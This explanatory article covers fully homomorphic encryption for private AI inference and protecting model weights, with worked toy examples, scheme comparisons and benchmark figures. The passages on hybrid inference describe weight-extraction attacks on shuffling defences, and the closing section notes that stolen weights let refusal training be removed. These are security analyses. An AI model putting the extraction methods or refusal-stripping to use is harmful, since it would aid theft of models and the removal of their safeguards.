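# Fully homomorphic encryption for AI safety and security

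## How a computer can work on data it cannot read

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer run any computation on encrypted data without the secret key. A user encrypts her data and sends the encrypted form (the ciphertext) to a computer that another party owns. The computer runs the whole calculation on the ciphertext and returns the result as another ciphertext. Only the holder of the secret key can decrypt the result into readable form (the plaintext), so the computer's owner learns neither the data nor the answer.

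Ordinary encryption protects a message in transit or a file on a disk, but a conventional program needs readable input, so anyone who wants a remote computer to process the data has to hand over either the data or the key. When someone types a question to a chatbot, for example, the connection hides the question from eavesdroppers, but the provider receives it in full. Researchers have proposed using FHE to avoid this, and also to protect a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) from theft, to audit models whose developers keep them secret, and to contain an AI that nobody trusts. All of these uses depend on the same few pieces of mathematics, and all require far more memory and computation than working on unencrypted data. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) puts this overhead at two to five orders of magnitude.

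### Who holds which key

An ordinary public-key scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a public key and a matching secret key. Encryption combines the public key, a message and fresh randomness into a ciphertext, and decryption uses the secret key to recover the message. A homomorphic scheme adds a fourth procedure, evaluation, which takes a description of a function f and ciphertexts of the messages m₁ to mₜ and produces a ciphertext that decrypts to f(m₁, …, mₜ). Craig Gentry, who built the first fully homomorphic scheme, stresses in his survey *Computing on the edge of chaos* (2014) that anyone can run evaluation without the secret key.

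The definition must rule out schemes in which the server returns the original ciphertexts with a description of f, leaving the user to decrypt them and compute f herself. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) therefore requires that the result be no larger than a fresh ciphertext and take no longer to decrypt, however complicated f is.

In practice, the computation also uses a third kind of key, called an evaluation key. When a user wants a private answer from a model, her device generates the keys and keeps the secret one. It sends the server her encrypted input and a set of evaluation keys, which contain pieces of the secret key in encrypted form. The server needs these for the harder operations, but its operator cannot use them to decrypt anything. The model itself can stay readable on the server, as it does in the language-model system described in *Cachemir*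 (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026).

As Gentry points out, the program can be encrypted as well as the data, because a program is only another kind of data for an interpreter to process. The result is encrypted either way, so the holder of the secret key decides who can read it. The proposed uses of FHE in AI differ largely in who holds that key.

Evaluation has to work for every possible function. Any computation can be broken down into logical operations on bits, and these can be written as arithmetic. For bits x and y, AND is xy, NOT is 1 − x, and OR is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A scheme that can add, subtract and multiply encrypted numbers indefinitely can therefore compute anything. The steps must follow a fixed plan, however, because a running time that depended on the data would reveal something about them, so a program under FHE always takes as long as its worst case. For example, a search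 through encrypted files must process every file, since skipping some would reveal to the server that those files did not matter.

### A worked example with small numbers

Modern FHE is based on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which is to recover a secret from noisy linear equations. A toy version is small enough to work through by hand.

Let all arithmetic be modulo 1,024, so that only the remainder after division by 1,024 counts, as on a clock with 1,024 hours. The secret key is the number 7. The possible messages are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the scheme encodes a message m as 256m, which spaces the four messages evenly round the clock. To encrypt, one draws a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

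b = 7a + 256m + e (mod 1,024).

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Encrypting the message 1 with a = 300 and an error of 3 gives 2,100 + 256 + 3 = 2,359, which leaves a remainder of 311, so the ciphertext is (300, 311). Encrypting 2 with a = 500 and an error of −5 gives 3,500 + 512 − 5 = 4,007, which leaves a remainder of 935, so the ciphertext is (500, 935).

A server that holds these two pairs but not the key can add the encrypted 1 and 2 without seeing either number or their sum. It adds the pairs entry by entry. The first entries add up to 800, and the second to 1,246, which wraps to 222. The owner of the key decrypts (800, 222) by subtracting 7 times the first entry from the second: 222 − 5,600 = −5,378, which is 766 on the clock. The nearest multiple of 256 is 768, which stands for 3.

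The 766 is 2 less than 768 because the errors were added too (3 − 5 = −2). Cryptographers call this small random error noise. In binary, the message occupies the top two bits of a ten-bit number and the noise occupies the eight bits below. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) gives the general rule that rounding removes the noise as long as it stays below half the scaling factor, which here means below 128. If the error on an encryption of 1 reached 130, decryption would give 256 + 130 = 386. The nearest multiple of 256 would then be 512, so the owner would read 2, with no warning that the answer was wrong.

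Without the noise, every ciphertext of a known message would be an exact linear equation in the secret, and an attacker could recover the key from a handful of them with elementary algebra. The toy scheme is insecure even with noise, because an attacker can try all 1,024 keys. Real schemes replace the single secret number with a long list of numbers or a polynomial, and their security depends on how well the best attacks on LWE perform. The toy scheme also uses the secret key to encrypt. In a public-key version, the owner publishes what are effectively encryptions of zero, and anybody can encrypt a message by adding it to a random combination of some of them.

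### Noise and levels

Addition uses little of the noise budget. If no fresh ciphertext in the toy scheme has an error larger than 5, a sum of 25 of them is certain to decrypt correctly, and longer sums usually will too, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number uses more of the budget, because it multiplies the error by the same number. For example, three times (300, 311) is (900, 933), which decrypts to 777. That rounds to 768 and gives the right answer, 3, but the error has grown from 3 to 9.

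To multiply two ciphertexts together, the server has to multiply the two expressions that decryption would compute, while treating the secret s as an unknown:

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The computer can work out the three coefficients from the ciphertexts alone. The product represents (256m₁ + e₁)(256m₂ + e₂). Dividing by 256 gives 256m₁m₂, the message the user wants, plus an error of m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ and some further terms, the largest of which come from wrapping round the clock. Each old error is now multiplied by another number, and these multipliers are large in a real scheme because it uses large numbers.

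A simpler scheme in Gentry's 2010 article, which uses whole numbers instead of lattices, shows how fast the noise grows. Multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies their noises, so the lengths of the noises in bits add up. Two ciphertexts with ten bits of noise each give a sum with about eleven bits and a product with about twenty. Multiplying two such products gives about forty bits, and multiplying two of those results gives about eighty. The growth depends on how many multiplications follow one another. A thousand multiplications done side by side add no more noise to any one ciphertext than a single multiplication does, but ten in a row may add so much that the result no longer decrypts correctly.

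Current schemes slow this growth with a technique similar to the division by 256. They start with an enormous modulus, the product of a chain of smaller numbers. After each multiplication, they divide the ciphertext by one number in the chain, which brings the noise back to roughly its former size and removes that number from the chain. A ciphertext's level is the number of successive multiplications it can still go through, so a ciphertext at level 13 can go through thirteen, and one at level 0 can go through none.

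Yu and colleagues allow thirteen successive multiplications, which a neural network uses up quickly. Encrypted arithmetic has no exponential function and no division, so programmers must build both from additions and multiplications. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes how this works for softmax, the function a language model uses to turn raw scores into proportions. One can approximate eˣ by (1 + x/128)¹²⁸, which takes seven successive squarings; for x = 1 it gives 2.708, where the true value is 2.718. To divide by a number a, one guesses its reciprocal, y, and improves the guess by replacing y with y(2 − ay). For a = 4, a first guess of 0.2 becomes 0.24 and then 0.2496. Each round takes two successive multiplications, so seven squarings and three rounds use up all thirteen. A language model computes a softmax in every layer, and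 Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers.

### Gentry's construction and bootstrapping

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea of computing on encrypted data in 1978. RSA, the public-key system that Rivest and Adleman had just invented with Adi Shamir, was a partial example because it lets anyone multiply encrypted numbers but not add them. Other schemes allowed only addition. For three decades nobody found a secure scheme that allowed unlimited use of both.

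Gentry found one in 2009, in his doctoral work at Stanford. He began with a lattice-based scheme that could perform a limited number of operations before the noise became too large. Decryption removes the noise by rounding, but it needs the secret key, which the server must not have. Gentry therefore had the server run the decryption procedure under encryption. Cryptographers call this step bootstrapping.

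Suppose the server in the toy example holds the ciphertext (800, 222), whose noise has grown close to the limit. The server also holds an evaluation key, which is an encryption of the secret 7. It treats 800 and 222 as known numbers and evaluates the recipe "222 minus 800 times the secret, wrapped and rounded" on the encrypted secret. The recipe gives 3 on the unencrypted secret, so on the encrypted secret it gives a ciphertext of 3. The rounding removes the old noise. The recipe's operations add some new noise, but the amount depends only on how complicated decryption is, not on how noisy the old ciphertext was. If there is room left for at least one more addition or multiplication before the next refresh, the computation can continue indefinitely.

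Gentry explains this with a jeweller who does not trust her workers. She gives them gold and diamonds in a locked box with gloves built into its side, but the gloves stiffen after a minute of use. So she also supplies a second box, which has the key to the first one locked inside. When the gloves stiffen, a worker pushes the first box into the second through a slot, unlocks it there with the second box's gloves, and keeps working. The scheme works as long as unlocking takes less than a minute.

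The decryption procedure of Gentry's initial scheme was slightly too complicated for the scheme to evaluate, so he had to publish a disguised hint about the secret key that let most of the work of decryption happen beforehand. The hint required an extra assumption about what attackers cannot do. Gentry estimated that the computation needed to evaluate decryption in the lattice scheme grew roughly as the sixth power of the security parameter, the number that sets how hard the scheme is to break. Later schemes dropped the hint and enormously reduced the computation. They kept bootstrapping, which leaves an unresolved security question that Gentry had pointed out, because the server usually holds an encryption of the secret key under that same key. Nobody knows of an attack that exploits this in the schemes people use, but it is typically difficult to prove that none exists.

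### Which scheme suits which task

Most current work uses schemes from three families. According to *TFHE-SBC* (2025), all of them build on LWE or on Ring-LWE, a faster version that uses polynomials instead of single numbers. They differ in what they encrypt and in how they handle the noise.

BGV and BFV, named after their inventors' initials, compute exactly on whole numbers modulo some fixed number. The draft FHE standard from ISO, the international standards body, classes them under exact arithmetic. *Zeppelin* (2026) lists counting, database queries and finding the entries that two private lists share as tasks that need exact answers. However, a value that outgrows the fixed number wraps round to a quite different one. Early encrypted neural networks used these schemes. According to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026), their builders had to convert the weights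 to whole numbers and keep the networks shallow, partly because bootstrapping took so much computation.

TFHE encrypts single bits or small whole numbers, and its strength is bootstrapping. While refreshing a ciphertext, it can look up the encrypted value in a table and return the matching entry, so one operation both removes noise and applies a function. *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) calls this programmable bootstrapping. The table can hold any function, including functions with sharp corners that polynomials approximate badly, such as the rule, common in neural networks, that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. But TFHE processes values one at a time, and a large network has billions of them.

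CKKS does approximate arithmetic on real numbers, and most encrypted neural networks use it. It treats the noise like the rounding error that any computer makes with decimal fractions. The answer is therefore slightly inexact, but a neural network can tolerate that. Yu and colleagues replaced the non-polynomial functions in Llama-3-8B with polynomial approximations of the kind CKKS needs. The modified model scored 71.57 per cent on a test of recognising paraphrases, against 71.32 per cent for the original.

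In CKKS, bootstrapping restores a ciphertext's levels but leaves the noise in place, as Ko explains. Rounding cannot remove the noise because there are no gaps between permitted messages, as there were between 256 and 512 in the toy. The procedure reinterprets a ciphertext at level 0 as one with the full-length modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of the old, small modulus to the message. It then removes that multiple with a polynomial that approximates a sine wave whose period is the old modulus. Adding whole periods does not change the value of a sine, and a sine is almost a straight line near zero, so a small message passes through nearly unchanged. With the settings of Yu and colleagues, this takes fifteen successive multiplications, which use more than half of the levels and leave thirteen for useful work.

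### Packing, rotations and key switching

CKKS is used in machine learning mostly because of packing, which means storing many numbers in the slots of one ciphertext so that one operation acts on all of them. Packing works because when two polynomials are multiplied, the value of the product at any point is the product of their values at that point. CKKS takes a list of numbers and finds a polynomial that has those numbers as its values at certain fixed points. One addition or multiplication of encrypted polynomials then adds or multiplies every pair of values at once. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients has 65,536 such points, but they are complex numbers that come in mirror-image pairs, and the value at one point of a pair fixes the value at the other, which leaves 32,768 independent slots.

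Addition and multiplication combine only numbers in the same slot position. A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which add up products from many positions, so the server also needs rotation, an operation that shifts every number in a ciphertext along by a chosen number of slots. To add up four packed numbers, the server rotates the ciphertext by two slots and adds it to the original, then rotates the result by one slot and adds it to the unrotated result. Every slot then holds the total. Each step doubles how many numbers are included in each slot's sum, so fifteen rotations are enough to sum all 32,768 slots.

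A rotation rearranges the encrypted message by a substitution in the underlying polynomials. The rotated ciphertext then decrypts under a secret key altered by the same substitution, and no longer under the original key, s. Multiplication causes a similar problem because the formula for the product of two ciphertexts contains s², which the owner's decryption procedure does not handle. Key switching fixes both problems. The server uses an evaluation key, which is an encryption of s² or of the altered key under the original key, to convert the ciphertext into one that decrypts normally. Each amount of rotation needs its own evaluation key, and these keys are large.

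Njungle and colleagues, who work on image recognition, attribute more than half the time of a run to rotations. Lim and colleagues say bootstrapping is often the bottleneck for language models, followed by rotations and by multiplications of one ciphertext with another. The two statements are compatible because bootstrapping in CKKS itself consists largely of rotations and multiplications. When Yu and colleagues used an ordinary processor, bootstrapping took about three quarters of the time for a typical layer.

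Much of the progress in this field has therefore come from arranging numbers cleverly. When Llama-3-8B produces one token (a word or piece of a word), each step works on a list of 4,096 numbers, which fills only an eighth of a ciphertext. Yu and colleagues fill the unused slots with interleaved copies of the list and use each copy for part of the matrix multiplication. Their method needs 52 rotations for such a multiplication, compared with 375 for an earlier packing method adapted to the same ciphertext.

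### How large a ciphertext is

The published settings for language models make the cost in memory easy to work out. Yu and colleagues use polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, which give 32,768 slots, and a modulus of 1,763 bits. A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, so at the full modulus it takes up

2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits = 231 million bits, or about 29 megabytes.

That is about 880 bytes for each of the 32,768 numbers, whereas an ordinary language model stores a number in 2 bytes. *MOAI* (2026), a rival system, uses the same number of coefficients and a modulus of 1,743 bits, which gives a ciphertext within two per cent of the same size.

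This figure is a maximum, because a ciphertext's modulus shrinks as it loses levels, which makes the ciphertext smaller, and part of the full modulus is used only for bootstrapping and key switching. In the modulus chain that Yu and colleagues describe, level 0 has about 53 bits and each further level adds about 41. A ciphertext at level 13 therefore has a modulus of about 586 bits and takes up 9.6 megabytes, or about 290 bytes for each number. At level 0 it takes up 0.9 megabytes, or 27 bytes for each number, which is still thirteen times the ordinary size. The sizes per number assume that every slot holds useful data.

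A longer modulus allows more multiplications between refreshes, but it also makes the encryption easier to break unless the polynomials are lengthened too, which slows every operation. Both systems use settings from a published security standard, chosen so that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. These systems leave the weights unencrypted, but the server must still encode them as polynomials before multiplying them by ciphertexts, which makes them much larger. At 2 bytes each, the 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B fit into 16 gigabytes; Yu and colleagues report that the encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes.

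### What FHE hides and what it leaves open

With FHE, a server operator who doesn't have the secret key learns nothing from the ciphertexts about the input, the output or any value in between, as long as the encryption isn't broken. The operator can still see that a computation took place, how large it was and who requested it, and also knows the program if they supplied it.

FHE does not prove that the server ran the right program. It is useful because anyone can alter what is inside a ciphertext, but this also lets a dishonest server make changes that nobody asked for. In the toy example, the server could subtract 256 from the second entry of the sum before returning it. The owner would then receive (800, 990), decrypt it to 510 and read 2 where she should have read 3, and nothing about the ciphertext would look wrong. Yu and colleagues, like most of the literature, assume that the server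 may try to learn the data but follows the protocol. The draft ISO standard does not cover verifying the function. A provider could therefore run a cheaper model than it promised, and encryption alone would not expose it.

Other techniques fill this gap or serve as alternatives to FHE. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. A server could in principle attach one to its answer to show that it had run the agreed program, though producing the proof would add to the computation already needed to work on encrypted data.

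Trusted hardware (also called a trusted execution environment) is a chip that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and attests to what code is running. The data are readable inside the chip, so their secrecy depends on the manufacturer's design and the chip's resistance to tampering.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) protocols let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. MPC avoids much of the heavy arithmetic of FHE, but the parties must either exchange large amounts of data during the computation or rely on a third party that will not collude with any of them.

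## The case for private inference

Private inference means running a model on a user's input without the provider learning the input or the answer. At present, a chatbot's provider can read every prompt and promises to handle it well, for example by not training on it. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, objects that a promise cannot prevent a breach, an acquisition or a change in terms. Even if the provider was sincere, any of these can lead to the data being used differently, because the data were readable all along.

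With FHE, users don't have to rely on a provider's promise to keep their data private. Someone who copies the server's disks gets only ciphertexts, and so does a company that buys the provider. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR Homomorphic Encryption*, also names insiders and search warrants as dangers. He cites Google Maps, which moved location histories onto users' own devices in late 2024, at least partly in response to American police warrants for the records of everyone near a given place.

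The obvious alternative to FHE is to run the model on the user's device. This requires a device powerful enough to run the model and a provider willing to hand it over. The case for FHE is therefore strongest when both the data and the model must stay private, as when a hospital wants to analyse patient records with a model that its owner will not release. The case is weaker for the open models that researchers use in their demonstrations, because a hospital could download Llama-3-8B and run it on its own computers. De Poorter responds that companies that keep their data in-house have to buy expensive hardware and settle for smaller models, and he hopes to make encrypted AI cheaper than that by 2029.

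De Poorter has a commercial interest in FHE as chief executive of Belfort, a start-up that released Bel-0, a public chatbot running entirely under FHE, on 30 November 2026. Lim and colleagues name Zama and Cornami as other companies working on FHE for language models. They list Duality Technologies, often associated with FHE, among those that use trusted hardware instead. Google's interest is less direct. Kun works there on HEIR, a free compiler that converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data, and he wants to use it to help decide which special chips Google should install in its data centres. In Google's official announcement, *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026), he argues that FHE turns the choice between privacy and useful features into a question of cost.

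### One prompt through an encrypted transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a system that runs Llama-3-8B under CKKS on a 128-token prompt.

The user's device first splits the prompt into tokens, looks up each token's list of 4,096 numbers in the model's embedding table, and encrypts the lists. For a 128-token prompt, the lists contain 524,288 numbers, enough to fill 16 ciphertexts of 32,768 slots. The server would need a lot of compute to do the lookup itself, because any search under FHE has to process every row. The device therefore needs a copy of the table, which for Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 rows and takes up about a gigabyte. Sharing the table doesn't matter for an open model, but the owner of a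 secret model would have to give away this part of it.

In each layer, the server first normalises the numbers by rescaling them to a standard size. It then multiplies them by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for every token. The server can read the weights, so this step multiplies ciphertexts by known numbers. The server then computes attention, which lets each token use information from the ones before it. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of the earlier tokens to get a score for each, turns the scores into proportions with softmax, and uses the proportions to take a weighted average of the values. Both factors in each of these multiplications are encrypted, so the server has to do more key switching. The layer ends with a second normalisation and a feed-forward network, which is made up of more weight matrices and a curved function called SiLU.

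Each operation requires its numbers to be in particular slots, and rearranging them between operations takes rotations. Fan and colleagues arranged the numbers so that the query-key product leaves the scores in the right slots for softmax, and softmax leaves the proportions in the right slots for the next product. When they adapted an earlier system, THOR, to the same model, encoding the weights was the main bottleneck in the linear steps, so Themis reuses each encoded piece of a weight matrix for several input ciphertexts. Themis ran about four and a half times as fast as the adapted THOR on the same hardware.

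### Replacing curves with polynomials

The server has to build SiLU and normalisation, like softmax, out of additions and multiplications. SiLU multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. GELU, which many older models use, has nearly the same shape. Between −4 and 4, the polynomial

p(x) = 0.035 + 0.5x + 0.193x² − 0.0048x⁴

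stays within about 0.035 of SiLU. Outside that range the error grows quickly:

| x | SiLU(x) | p(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.072 | −0.106 | −0.034 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.730 | −0.031 |
| 4 | 3.928 | 3.894 | −0.034 |
| 6 | 5.985 | 3.762 | −2.223 |
| 8 | 7.997 | −3.274 | −11.271 |
| 10 | 10.000 | −23.665 | −33.665 |

At x = 8, even the sign of the polynomial's output is wrong. An ordinary program would check whether x was above 4 and, if so, return x. CKKS would have to approximate that check with a polynomial, which works badly because the check jumps suddenly at 4. The server also cannot look at x to detect the error, so the bad value passes into the next layer.

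Engineers therefore have to know in advance how large the numbers inside the model will get. A wider range or a smaller permitted error needs a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels and so requires more bootstrapping. For a function of limited smoothness, a standard bound on the necessary degree grows in proportion to the width of the range. Fan and colleagues start from a maximum error of 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, roughly 140 times stricter than the example above.

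Language models make this harder because a few of their internal numbers are far larger than the rest. Some of these arise at special tokens at the start of the text. Following earlier work, Fan and colleagues put a fixed public prefix before every prompt and compute its keys and values in advance, without encryption. Other large values recur in the same few positions of the list of internal numbers across layers. Multiplying by a suitable matrix spreads them over many positions, and engineers can build that matrix into the weights in advance, so it adds no encrypted computation.

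To check their ranges, Fan and colleagues compared the sizes of these numbers on two collections of general text, WikiText-2 and C4. The typical ratio between the collections was 1.0, although some positions in some layers differed. This supports the ranges for ordinary prose, but it is weaker evidence for source code or medical notes, which are among the prompts people most want to hide. Fan and colleagues add safety margins and checks for values outside the range.

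Softmax needs an exponential, which also grows quickly outside a narrow range. Themis computes softmax on scaled-down scores, then repeatedly squares the resulting proportions and divides them by their new total. Each round has the same effect as doubling the scores. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give proportions of 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring these gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each by their total of 0.607 gives 0.881 and 0.119, the proportions for scores of 2 and 0. Normalisation divides by the square root of an average, v, so the server uses another polynomial, fitted to 1/√v.

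All these polynomials use up levels, which bootstrapping restores. Earlier methods allowed bootstrapping only between one operation of the network and the next. Yu and colleagues also allow it in the middle of a nonlinear function, because when a model generates one token at a time, the intermediate values fit into a single ciphertext. They search for the best places to bootstrap within one layer and use the same places in the other layers, which have the same shape. This roughly halves the time spent on bootstrapping.

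### The cache and the next token

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens' keys and values, an ordinary server stores them in a key-value cache. Under FHE the cache consists of ciphertexts, and earlier packing methods handle its growth poorly because they assumed a fixed size. Yu and colleagues interleave the keys of many tokens in one ciphertext and spread each value over several, so that a new token's entries can be added with little extra computation. They report that this makes inference 11 to 133 times as fast as THOR, which has no cache.

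After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and one must be chosen. Finding the highest score under encryption would take a long series of comparisons. A knockout tournament among about 128,000 candidates has 17 rounds, and each comparison needs a polynomial that approximates a step function. The polynomial is least accurate when the two scores are close. The server would then have to look up the encrypted winner's embedding, again by processing the whole table. Choosing a token at random, weighted by score, as chatbots often do, would add more steps.

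Current systems avoid the problem by having the user's device choose each token. Kun wrote in September 2026 that every encrypted language model he knew of sent its output back after each token, for the client to decrypt and prepare the next input. FHE usually lets the user send a query and wait for the result, but here the user can do that only for each token, not for a whole answer. With ciphertexts of the size that Yu and colleagues use, the scores for one token would fill four ciphertexts, or about 3.6 megabytes even at level 0, so the device would download about a gigabyte for an answer of 300 tokens. The device also sees the score of every possible token, which reveals more about the model than the chosen words alone.

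### Sending the nonlinear steps back to the user

If the device has to take part anyway, it could do more of the computation. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes Safhire, a design in which the server does only the linear steps. After each one, the device decrypts the result, applies the nonlinear function exactly, encrypts the answer afresh and sends it back. Fresh encryption resets the noise, so the server never needs bootstrapping, which took 63 to 82 per cent of the running time in the paper's fully encrypted baseline.

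In an image recognition test with a small network called ResNet-20, Safhire took 114 seconds on one processor thread, compared with 867 seconds for the fully encrypted system. That timing was for 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the accuracy results are for 12 and 16 bits. At 16 bits, Safhire's fastest run took 189 seconds, and its accuracy was 90.0 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for the fully encrypted system. Going from 16 bits to 12 reduced accuracy from 70 per cent to 49 for ResNet-34, a larger network, but by less than half a percentage point for the two smaller networks tested.

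Safhire needs one exchange for each linear block, whereas a fully encrypted network needs only one in total. A language model would need many more. Llama-3-8B has two normalisations, a softmax and a SiLU in each of its 32 layers, so it would need about 128 exchanges per token. If each took 50 milliseconds, communication alone would take more than six seconds per token.

The prompt stays hidden in this design, but the weights become easier to steal. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. A client who sends x = 0 gets back b. If she then sends a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, she gets b plus the first column of W, and she can find the other columns the same way. Safhire therefore shuffles each result before returning it. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, works the same in any order, and the server can undo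 the shuffle in the next round. Biswas and colleagues concede that clients can learn some of the weights' values, but argue that they cannot reconstruct the model without the order. A layer with 512 outputs has far too many possible orderings to try.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, found that the values reveal much even without their order. Suppose a column of weights is (3, 1, 2) and b is zero. The client might receive 2.1, 3.2 and 0.9, shuffled and with some noise. Rounding and sorting these values gives 1, 2 and 3, whatever the shuffle was. The noise cannot protect the weights because it must be small enough for honest clients to round away. Kim and Lee recovered these sorted lists without error for all 21 linear layers of a Safhire-style ResNet-20, using 5,712 queries. The lists are enough to identify a model or the model it was derived from, and they help with other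 extraction attacks, but they are not a working copy.

For transformers, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. They attacked protocols that compute the linear steps with MPC and show the client shuffled values. Their method produces several runs with almost identical internal values, then matches each value to its nearest counterpart in the other runs to put all the runs in the same order. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the weights, with rows and columns rearranged in a way that does not affect what the model computes. For GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, the queries cost about a dollar. Shuffling is weak protection for a valuable model, although both of these models are tiny by current standards. The attack also does not carry over directly to Safhire, because it relies on small random errors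 in the MPC protocol.

Masking the values protects them better. In *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the server adds a random number to each encrypted value before the client decrypts it. On the toy scheme's 1,024-hour clock, a value of 300 and a mask of 900 give 176. The client can't infer the original value from 176, because any value could have produced it with some mask. The client holds 176, the server holds the mask, and the two use MPC to compute the nonlinear function on these pieces. If both sides follow the protocol, the client learns only the final answer. MPC can also compare hidden numbers, so FESC, unlike the SiLU example, can choose a formula based on the input x. It uses a degree-4 polynomial between −4 and 4, and returns zero below that range and x above it.

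FESC avoids bootstrapping in its main tests, but the client and server must exchange data several times in each layer. Processing a document of 2,048 tokens generates 73.8 gigabytes of traffic, which would take more than an hour and a half to send over a 100-megabit connection. Computation and communication together took 77 minutes on one graphics processor with a fast local network. Zhu and colleagues replaced the transformer with Mamba-2, a design without attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. Their system sorts legal, scientific and patent documents into categories, and they leave text generation for future work.

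### Where FHE already works

FHE is already in everyday use for tasks much smaller than running a chatbot. Apple uses it to let iPhones search databases without revealing what they are looking for. Live Caller ID Lookup, for example, lets a phone check an incoming number against a company's list of known callers and spam numbers. The phone encrypts the number, the server computes on the encrypted query and the whole database, and the phone decrypts the matching entry. In the simplest version of this technique, the query is a list of encrypted zeros with a single encrypted 1. The server multiplies each entry by the corresponding encrypted number and adds up the results, leaving only the entry the phone wanted. According to *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, the feature uses BFV, one of the exact schemes. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* adds that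 the feature hides the phone's IP address and uses anonymous authentication.

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search recognises landmarks in a user's photos. A model on the phone finds the part of a picture that may show a landmark and turns it into a list of numbers. The phone encrypts the list, and the server compares it with those of known landmarks without decrypting it. Comparing it with every landmark in the world would take too long, so the phone first works out which section of the database is relevant and tells the server unencrypted. This could reveal roughly what is in the photo, so the phone mixes in fake queries and sends everything through a relay run by another company. Apple then cannot tell which queries are real or which ones came from the same person.

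Google's four HEIR examples are demonstrations, not products. Kun gives the time for one prediction on a single processor thread:

| Task | Time under FHE |
|---|---|
| Detecting credit-card fraud | 2 seconds |
| Detecting anomalies in network traffic | 30 seconds |
| Recommending content | 5 minutes |
| Recognising a spoken trigger word (hotword) | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector takes half a millisecond without encryption and about two seconds with FHE, which makes it about 4,000 times slower. Two seconds may be acceptable, though, and the model is small enough that its input fits into one ciphertext and it needs no bootstrapping. Graphics processors help a lot. Kun's colleagues ran the recommendation model on one in about half a second, compared with 10 milliseconds for the unencrypted version on an ordinary processor. A trigger-word detector that takes twenty minutes is useless, but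 Kun says he knows how to fix several causes of the delay.

Kun looks for tasks that a modest model can do, and says that many teams at Google have gained nothing from transformers and still use designs much like those of 2020. He also wants few simultaneous users, because each needs separate evaluation keys. The largest HEIR examples need about 40 gigabytes of keys per user, and language models need hundreds of gigabytes. At 40 gigabytes each, the keys for a million users would take up 40 petabytes, or about 2,000 large hard drives. (Kun's figure of 512 drives is too low by a factor of about four.) Loading one user's keys onto a graphics processor can take as long as the computation, and the keys occupy memory that other users need. Most of the key material is for bootstrapping, which Apple's lookups don't need.

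FHE also suits a task better if nobody is waiting for the answer. Kun suggests that a factory could let the manufacturer of its machines diagnose them without revealing how much it produces, or that two companies could compute joint statistics once a month, in which case it would hardly matter if the computation took a week. A chatbot, by contrast, has to run a large model hundreds of times in a row while the user waits, and a popular one has millions of users.

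Finally, the provider should not need to know the result. If a company checks fingerprints under FHE, it cannot tell whether a fingerprint matched. It could ask the user's device, but a dishonest user would claim a match unless she also had to supply a zero-knowledge proof that she decrypted the result correctly. Chatbots seem to meet this condition, since a provider can deliver an answer without reading it, but only if the provider does not want to check prompts or answers for misuse.

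## The case for encrypting model weights

Private inference protects a user's data from a model's provider. FHE could in principle also hide the provider's model weights from anyone who breaks into the computers that run the model. Most published systems encrypt only the prompt and leave the weights readable on the server.

### What a thief gains

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can close the accounts of people who keep making them. But someone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without monitoring, and the company cannot take the copy back.

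*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts. It focuses on the weights because they contain the whole product of an expensive process. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run it on. RAND estimated at the time that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights have already leaked, as when those of Meta's LLaMA model spread online in 2023.

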